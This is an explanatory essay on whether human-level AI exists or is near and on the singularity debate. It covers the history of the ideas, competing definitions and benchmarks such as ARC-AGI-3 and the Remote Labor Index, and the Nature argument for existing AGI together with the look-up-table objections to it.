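# The Claim That Human-Level Artificial Minds Are Imminent, and the Singularity Debate

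## What is claimed, and the background needed to judge it

Human-level artificial intelligence, which researchers usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. For decades, only a small group of enthusiasts took the goal seriously. That changed with language models, which are neural networks that engineers train first to predict text and then to answer, reason and act. By 2026, some leaders of the companies that build these models held that human-level AI had arrived. A few added that the world had entered a singularity, a period when machine intelligence drives technological change so fast that people can no longer predict it from past experience.

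### Three claims

People who argue about this often run three claims together, and then treat evidence for one as evidence for the rest:

- The existence claim: human-level AI exists now.
- The means claim: everything needed to build it exists, so it is at most a few years away.
- The singularity claim: human-level AI will bring a singularity, and it is possible to estimate the date.

All of these claims have serious defenders. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego (Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks) defended the existence claim in a comment in the journal *Nature*. According to Johnson's account for the university, they concluded that current language models have general intelligence to the extent that individual people do. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the means claim in January 2025, when he wrote that the company was confident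 it knew how to build AGI, as TIME reported. By July 2026 he was also saying that we are in the singularity, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026).

Two hypothetical cases show that one of these claims can be true without another. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that matches a competent professional at every kind of thinking but costs far more per hour than the professional earns. The existence claim would then be true, but a singularity need not follow, because hiring people to do the research would still be cheaper. Or suppose that every necessary idea is already in print, but the training run needs a data center that nobody will finish before 2029. The means claim would then be true and the existence claim false.

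Suppose that language models are a dead end and the only workable route is to copy a scanned human brain, neuron by neuron. If scanners improve at a steady pace that puts the first copy in the 2060s, and a runaway follows, the singularity claim is true and the other two are false. The singularity claim can also be half true, if a runaway is coming but its date can't be predicted, just as seismologists are sure that the San Andreas fault will produce another large earthquake but cannot name the year.

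Anyone who denies that the means to build human-level AI exist must also deny that human-level AI exists. But someone can deny that it exists and still think the means are available. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. On that view, today's systems fall well short of human level, however well they do on tests.

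Real positions mix the claims in similar ways. Chen and his colleagues argue that general intelligence does not require superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly all kinds of thinking), so their case for the existence claim does not support the prediction of a singularity. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, defends something close to the means claim in Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He expects that people looking back from 2035 will find no fundamental idea beyond the ones OpenAI already had. But he also expected progress on reasoning to slow as the easy improvements ran out, so he was not predicting runaway growth.

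### How the systems work

A language model is a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during pre-training. Engineers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed it through the network. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. If the network gave that token probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The software repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

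Predicting the next word may require broad knowledge. A network that has to continue a legal argument or finish a sum does better if it has learned some law and arithmetic. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that the task demands considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and that once a model has mastered language, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things.

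Pre-training takes a large amount of calculation, or compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. McGrew describes a model's intelligence as "log linear" in compute, so each equal step up in ability requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. If one step takes ten times as much compute, three steps take a thousand times as much. A run also occupies a whole data center for months, and the next big jump has to wait for a new data center, which takes years. So anyone who projects steady progress into the future assumes that somebody will keep multiplying the hardware or find ways to need less of it.

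Pre-training produces something closer to intuition than to thought. McGrew gives the example of multiplying two five-digit numbers, which most adults can do, but only with scratch paper. Early language models had to answer immediately. Users could coax a model into writing out its steps, but it had few examples to learn from, since people mostly publish the finished answer without the thinking that led to it.

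Models learned this habit through reinforcement learning. Trainers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises or code that must pass a test. The model writes many attempts at each, including its working, which researchers call a chain of thought. The software then adjusts the parameters to make the kind of working that led to right answers more likely, and the kind that led to wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. *The case for AGI by 2030*, a 2025 essay, says that within about a year this method took models past people with doctorates on difficult science questions, and to expert level on coding tasks that take about an hour. The method needs a way to check answers, which much human work lacks. McGrew's answer is that the skill carries over, so that practice at mathematics also improves legal reasoning. A good part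 of the means claim depends on how far that is true.

An agent is a language model that uses tools and takes many steps by itself to finish a task. A program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an instruction, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Fried (2026) describes OpenAI's demonstrations of its model GPT-6 Astra, which included formatting a legal contract, laying out a printed circuit board and filling in a draft tax return.

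Long tasks are harder than short ones, even when no single step is difficult, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 37%, of completing a hundred steps correctly. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. Small gains in reliability, or in catching errors, can therefore look like sudden leaps in what agents can do.

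An agent's parameters usually stay fixed while it works. It can reread its notes, but the work doesn't change the network itself, whereas a new employee is better at the job after six months. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company to build systems capable of continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after a system has been put to use.

### Scores and dates

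A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. Because the tasks stay the same, many forecasts start by plotting the scores of successive models and extending the line. But a score covers only the tasks in the set, some of the answers may have leaked into the training text, and once every good model scores near 100%, the scores no longer show which is better. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Fried reported that Astra set new records on several scientific evaluations, but added that it remained to be seen how well the model would do such work in the real world without critical errors.

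Forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level are called timelines. People usually summarize a timeline by its median date, the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2033 and 75% by 2050, and leaves the remaining 25% for "later or never". Her median date is 2033, which means she thinks human-level AI is as likely as not to have arrived by the end of that year, not that she predicts it will arrive in that year. A second forecaster might have the same median but give only a 2% chance by 2028. A headline would report that the two agree, but their forecasts have very different implications for a government deciding what to do next year.

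### Where the ideas came from

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to deserve discussion, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing granted that a machine might think in a way quite unlike ours and lose the game for that reason, so failure would prove little. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. It took about seventy-five years. In March 2025, Johnson reports, researchers at San Diego found that interrogators took the language model GPT-4.5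 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans.

The statistician I. J. Good went beyond Turing's question of whether a machine could match us and asked what would happen if one surpassed us. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every person could design better machines still. This is the origin of the idea of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. Good's argument starts from superintelligence, so anyone who wants to start the loop from human-level AI has to explain how AI would get from one to the other. Good also believed that the builders would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. The makers of language models mostly went ahead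 without that understanding, and as Bergen puts it, "We do not understand why we were successful."

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tied the word "singularity" to machines of this kind. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) traces the word to a remark by John von Neumann, which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recorded, that technical progress was approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, but for Vinge the essence of the singularity was superhuman intelligence. He expected it within about thirty years and thought it would bring a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". AI was only one of his routes to it. Computer networks might also "wake up", people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain.

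In about 2002, the researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which they knew would annoy people. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Goertzel already had doubts about the word "general", because no real intelligence is good at everything. He learned some years later that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in 1997.

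A small community adopted the term. It had kept going through the 1990s, when, as Goertzel told Musser, anyone who talked of building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". Its members expected machines to surpass the human level eventually, but they distinguished generality from superhuman ability. Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, so two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

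Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea of the singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity around 2045. He expected people alive then to merge with computers and share in the new intelligence. Vinge had been more pessimistic and counted human extinction among the possible outcomes.

### What AI can do in December 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic's language model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, notes that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists other results that AI systems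 helped produce within the same ten days: proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty, a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity, a proposed new definition of the Standard Model of particle physics, and many solved problems in combinatorics, some of them solved by a 16-year-old running her own AI pipeline on a laptop. People still choose the problems, supply the initial strategies and work out what the results mean.

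## What counts as a human-level mind, and how current systems measure up

In September 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already said he personally thought we had reached it. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. A loose definition such as "matches people across most kinds of thinking" is good enough for conversation, but it doesn't specify which people, which kinds of thinking, how reliably, or with what help. Researchers have answered those questions very differently, and Astra does far better by some of their standards than by others.

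### Passing for a person

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the version of Turing's imitation game in which interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to pick the person. An interrogator who can't tell the difference will pick the machine about half the time.

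GPT-4.5 got its 73% win rate when prompted to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When prompted only to convince the interrogator that it was human, it won 36% of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 won 56% with the persona. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, so the interrogators weren't simply guessing.

So the same network passed or failed depending on a few lines of instructions about how to act. The interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from noticing which witness didn't know something that any AI would know, so to pass, a machine has to hide part of its ability. The test leaves out nearly everything that people do outside a short chat with a stranger, such as learning a job or finishing a long piece of work. Language models have shown that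 skill in conversation isn't a reliable sign that a system can do the rest, though it was reasonable to hope so in 1950.

In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin restates an old objection to judging minds by their output at all: a big enough look-up table could store a suitable reply to every possible conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. The table would have to be absurdly big, since a thousand keystrokes on a 30-key keyboard can produce about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ different texts and the visible universe has something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin grants this but replies that the point is conceptual: producing the right outputs is not the same as being intelligent.

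That objection applies to every standard in this section, because they all measure what a system does. In practice, test designers address it by writing new problems and keeping them secret, so that a system cannot have stored the answers in advance.

### Success in every computable environment

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that didn't mention people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent, π, sends actions to an environment, μ, which sends back observations and a reward. A card game fits this scheme, and so does a job, provided somebody specifies what earns reward. Write V(π, μ) for the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's universal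 intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Some such weighting is necessary, because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favor simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that among explanations that fit the evidence you should prefer the simplest.

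The formula gives more weight to simpler environments, as a toy case with two environments shows. Suppose the shortest program for a coin-guessing game takes 3 bits and the shortest program for chess takes 6, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. (Real programs are much longer.) A chess computer that wins every game of chess but earns nothing at coin-guessing scores 1/64, or about 0.016. A crude learner that loses every game of chess but collects half the available reward from coin-guessing scores 0.5 × 1/8, or about 0.063, four times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played championship chess, below a very basic program that tallies which actions have earned rewards in the past, because that program can pick up simple patterns in almost any environment.

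These scores depend mostly on the weights. K depends on the programming language, and although Legg and Hutter note that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, each added bit halves a task's weight. In a language where chess takes 2 bits and coin-guessing takes 6, the chess computer scores 0.25 and the learner scores 0.008. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

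A bigger practical problem is that no program can calculate K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a working test. The formula also doesn't specify where people fall in its ranking of agents, so it can't show whether Astra has reached human level.

### Breadth and depth

DeepMind's Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) later returned to comparing machines with people in *Position*, which scores a system on two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does compared with adults who have the relevant skill. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at least the 90th, and "Exceptional" at least the 99th. "Superhuman" means better than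 everybody. Generality is whether the system reaches that level on one clearly defined set of tasks or on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

Under this scheme, AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is superhuman and narrow. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at Emerging AGI because it wrote short essays competently but was weak at mathematics and unreliable about facts. They thought Competent AGI best matched what most earlier writers had meant by "AGI", and that no public system had reached that level.

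Competent AGI is a demanding level. Each task's comparison group includes only people who can do that task, so a system has to match the typical translator at translation and the typical programmer at programming. Very few humans would qualify. However, the levels exclude physical skills by design, and they don't require anyone to put the system to use.

The weak spot is the phrase "most cognitive tasks". Morris and colleagues acknowledged that firm ratings would require a standard set of tasks, which did not exist. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts a 2025 objection by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the scheme makes generality a yes-or-no matter. They proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system masters. Their objection seems right, because Morris and colleagues would give the same label to a system competent at 55% of tasks and one competent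 at 95%, even though the two would be very different in practice.

Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues), which divides thinking into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. The paper proposes giving the same unpublished tasks, with the same tools, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For each faculty, testers would report the percentage of these adults the system outperforms.

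This lowers the standard for specialist skill, because systems are now compared with educated adults in general. But Burnell and colleagues illustrate the comparison only with hypothetical systems, and they found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. So anyone who rates Astra as Competent or Expert overall is still relying on judgment for several of the most important faculties.

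### Ten abilities and one number

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does score AI systems. Its 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models. The paper defines AGI as an AI that thinks at least as broadly and as well as a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human test results.

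People learn three of the ten abilities at school: general knowledge, literacy and mathematics. Three more concern memory: holding information in mind while using it (working memory), storing new long-term memories, and retrieving them. The other four are reasoning about unfamiliar problems, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got all 10 points for literacy and for mathematics, 7 for reasoning, and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

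The zero matters more than the 57. Imagine three systems, and group the ten abilities into two sets of five.

| System | Knowledge, literacy, mathematics, memory retrieval, speed | Reasoning, working memory, memory storage, vision, hearing | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar | 100% each | 20% each | 60% | 45% | 33% |
| Apprentice | 20% each | 100% each | 60% | 45% | 33% |
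| All-rounder | 60% each | 60% each | 60% | 60% | 60% |

All three are equally close to AGI by the ordinary average, though the differences between them matter a great deal for judging whether human-level AI is near. The Scholar can pass almost any written exam, but in a year it will be no better at your job than on its first day. The Apprentice knows very little at first, but it reasons well and remembers what you teach it, so in a year it may well have overtaken the Scholar.

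The ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, a problem Fourati (2025) tries to fix in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, and the harmonic mean averages their reciprocals and inverts the result, so both drop sharply when any score is low. Fourati calculates a range of means, from the ordinary average to the harmonic, and averages the results. GPT-5 falls from 58% (one point above the original total) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

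I doubt that 24% is much more trustworthy than 58%.

 

The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero with a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on which number. Fourati's choice gives a geometric mean of 16%, while using 1% would give about 39% with no change in GPT-5 itself. None of these means can distinguish the Scholar from the Apprentice, either. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile along with the total.

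The ten abilities leave some things out by design. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities that are in the human theory, including touch, smell and movement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition excludes a system acting on its own initiative, doesn't require skills to carry over to unfamiliar conditions, and leaves unclear whether performing when prompted is enough.

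The 57% score is also out of date because it describes a model from 2025. People still quote it as a measure of how close AI is to AGI. As of August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, a French AI researcher, thinks most benchmarks measure the wrong thing. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes Chollet's 2019 argument, benchmarks measure skill, and with enough training data a developer can make a system skilled without giving it any general ability to reason. Chollet thinks benchmarks should instead measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. ARC Prize, the organization that runs Chollet's tests, accordingly counts a system as AGI only if it can learn everything that people can learn, and learn it just as efficiently.

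ARC Prize's current test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people solved all of them. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who finished it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because they come from different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories.

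The right score depends on what you want to know. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, including tools, since that is what people will use, though they admit the awkward consequence that a person would count as more intelligent for owning a calculator. The 99.9% score is the better measure of whether a machine can learn these games, because people get to keep their train of thought, and preserving Astra's gives it no information about the game that it hadn't already worked out.

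With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its efficiency on this test is surprising because ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

Efficiency can also be measured in money and training data. The 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, which would have paid for about 1,470 attempts by human players at ARC Prize's basic rate. Action counts also leave out training, because they begin when the game starts. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the whole internet first. It is reasonable to want that from a theory of intelligence, but how much data a system needs for training is a separate question from how quickly the finished system learns.

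ARC Prize calls Astra a major milestone but does not claim it is AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, which most of life lacks. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh describes ARC-AGI-3 as a test of fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which is one part of AGI. He suspects there will never be a single test for AGI because of the "general" in its name.

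### Hard tasks and paid work

If no single test is enough, a list of varied tasks might be. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a bet about ten different tasks and specified that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus had proposed a shorter list in 2022, and Morris and colleagues record its five tasks: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. The list of ten adds tasks such as writing a Pulitzer-caliber book and making a Nobel-caliber discovery.

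Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten look more like superintelligence than human-level AI. The objection has force, since hardly any human could do eight of the ten. A failure would therefore show little about whether a system had reached human level, though a success would be much stronger evidence.

In a September 2026 post that *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. That autumn, AI systems translated long, difficult proofs into computer-checkable code, which makes his claim hard to maintain for the mathematical task. Astra did this for OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and the AGI Society sensibly cautions against crediting one system with the combined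 work of several.

The AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests, and found no generally accepted one. For the imitation game it could point only to evidence from earlier GPT models. The scores it collected for Astra are uneven:

- 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems
- 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs
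- 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line
- 57.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields
- 41.4% on AutomationBench

Some of these scores have already been surpassed. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. But Astra's uneven profile still matters, because it would be very odd in a person. Someone who could solve nearly every problem in the top tier of FrontierMath would not normally struggle with office software.

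Economic definitions are based on what people will pay for, which avoids the argument about which mental abilities count. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has made billions without being intelligent. Profit also depends on prices, laws and competitors, so the same system could count as AGI in one market and not in another. The charter's wording is better, but Morris and colleagues point out that it misses abilities with no clear price.

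The most direct test of that wording is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Professionals had already done nearly all of these projects, and half took them more than 11.5 hours. The AI system gets the original brief and files. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

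In October 2025 the best system scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported the next big jump, to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, though testers had also improved the software around the models. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

41% is too high an estimate of the share of remote work AI can do, because Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require talking with people, and work whose results take time to judge, which make up much of an ordinary job. But the index also understates how close AI is to human level, because a second, equally good freelancer would sometimes produce something worse than the first, which puts human level somewhere below 100%. Even so, the charter's standard is systems that outperform people at most valuable work,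 and OpenAI's own flagship equals or beats them on only about a fifth of the projects in this sample. Fable 5.2's November score is much closer to half.

### Competence and experience

Everything so far concerns competence, or what a system can do. "Mind" can also mean conscious experience, or whether it feels like anything to be the system. Agüera y Arcas complains to Musser that many people who say "AGI" are really asking whether the system is conscious or has a soul.

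Intellectual ability and consciousness don't have to occur together. A mouse very probably feels pain but can't do algebra, while a calculator does arithmetic better than anyone and hardly anybody thinks it feels. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle gave the name "strong AI" to the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and genuinely understands, rather than just acting as if it does. Morris and colleagues leave this out of their definition because scientists don't agree on how to test whether a machine is conscious. Benchmark scores don't help, since a system would get the same score whether or not it was conscious.

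A system could also be competent without being intelligent, as in Maudlin's example of a look-up table. He thinks intelligence depends on how a system arrives at its answers, and someone could accept this without holding any view about feelings.

As its main defenders state it, the claim that a human-level mind exists requires only competence. Chen and his colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If Maudlin is right, that competence must also come from the right kind of process, but the claim still doesn't require consciousness. None of the scores above support the separate claim that such a mind has experiences like ours.

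The means claim also depends on competence, because engineers can test whether a new method makes a model better at law or programming but have no comparable way to test whether it makes the model feel anything. The singularity claim depends specifically on competence at the research that leads to better AI. A machine that designs its successor speeds up progress just as much whether or not it feels anything. Kurzweil's hope that people will merge with computers is an exception, because anyone considering that will want to know whether they would still be conscious afterward.

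## The argument that human-level AI already exists

The most careful published argument that a human-level mind already exists is a short comment in *Nature* by four scholars in San Diego, two of them philosophers. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026, seven months before OpenAI released Astra, and answers yes. It argues from the way people judge one another, so it needs no new benchmark or theory of the brain.

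### From behavior to intelligence

Put into numbered steps, using the passages that Daily Nous quotes, the argument runs:

1. People have general intelligence, which is roughly the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. Nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they have it. We infer it from what they say and do, and from the problems they solve.
3. Current AI systems behave in comparable ways.
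4. It would be biased to demand more of a machine than of a person.
5. So the best explanation of what these systems do is that they have general intelligence too.

Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. A doctor reasons the same way when she diagnoses a disease from its symptoms. Such an inference can be strong without being a proof, but it fails if another explanation fits the evidence just as well.

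A few people reject the first premise, though it seems safe. The four scholars mention the view that nothing, including humans, has general intelligence, but set it aside as too far from the usual debate. The blog post *Turing cycles* makes the milder objection that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another.

The premise is also ambiguous about which human it refers to. If a system must do almost everything that any person can do, then no individual has general intelligence, since nobody is a surgeon, a poet and a tax lawyer all at once, and the argument fails at its first step. If the comparison is with one ordinary person, people pass easily, but the list of tasks then includes everyday ones, such as getting better at a job over several months. Chen clearly means an individual, since he told Johnson that no single person can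 know everything or solve every problem.

The four sorted the evidence for the premise about comparable behavior into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They held that the best language models of early 2026 had met the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would be unfair because very few people would meet it.

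### Why language might be enough

More than two years earlier, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, had defended the same conclusion with a different argument. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), they argued that language models were already general rather than narrow systems. A chess program can't take questions about contract law, but a language model can be given any task that a user can describe in ordinary language, including tasks its makers never thought of.

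Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models of 2023 with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. Modern computers are vastly faster and more reliable, but historians recognize that ENIAC was already a general-purpose machine. The pair expected people to look back on early language models in the same way.

The unlimited range of tasks that language models accept is good evidence that they are general, but weak evidence that they have reached human level. A fluent English speaker can understand a request to land a plane without being able to do it, and the models of 2023 did many of the tasks they accepted badly. The case for human level therefore needs the evidence about expert performance that the San Diego group later added.

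### Block's look-up table

The oldest objection to inferring intelligence from behavior is a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block described a machine that could pass any typed test of intelligence while doing almost nothing. It works like this:

- Fix a time limit for the test, such as an hour. Only so many keystrokes fit into an hour, so the number of possible typed conversations is finite.
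- Programmers go through all of them in advance and store every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense.
- When the judge types a first line, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with that line, and types out the next one. When the judge replies, it finds a stored conversation that opens with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

Block's machine gives a sensible reply to whatever the judge types, but it only searches a list. Block said that it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

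Tim Maudlin used this case against the *Nature* comment in the discussion at Daily Nous. He argued that the comment's definition fails immediately, because a large enough lookup table could do every cognitive task that involves only a keyboard and a screen without having any intelligence.

The usual reply is that the table would be impossibly big. Maudlin answered that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the right behavior, how big it has to be is an open question. He added that language models have settled the question, because they are unintelligent systems that generally produce good outputs and fit inside a data center.

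In that last step, Maudlin uses language models as his example of an unintelligent system that behaves well, which assumes what he needed to show. Without that step, the table still shows that good outputs don't logically guarantee intelligence, so it refutes a definition of intelligence based on outputs alone. But the *Nature* argument doesn't depend on a guarantee. It rests on the best explanation of how real machines behave, and a machine that can't exist can't be that explanation.

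A rough calculation shows that a language model can't be a lookup table. Suppose that at each turn in a conversation there are just 100 things a person might sensibly type. After ten turns there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, different conversations, and the table needs a reply for each. A network with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is about one bit for every six million conversations. It can't have stored the replies, so it must work them out. It could do this in many ways, and some of them may be patchworks of shallow tricks that are no more intelligent than Block's machine.

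### Wax fruit

Another of Maudlin's arguments is harder to answer. He denied that we judge other people by behavior alone. We also know that they are humans using normal human brains and that they aren't reading the answers off a phone. In a grocery store, he argued, a quick look is enough to tell you that something grew on a tree. But if you learned that many people had spent a lot of time making things that merely look like fruit, a quick look would no longer be enough, and checking more carefully would not be biased.

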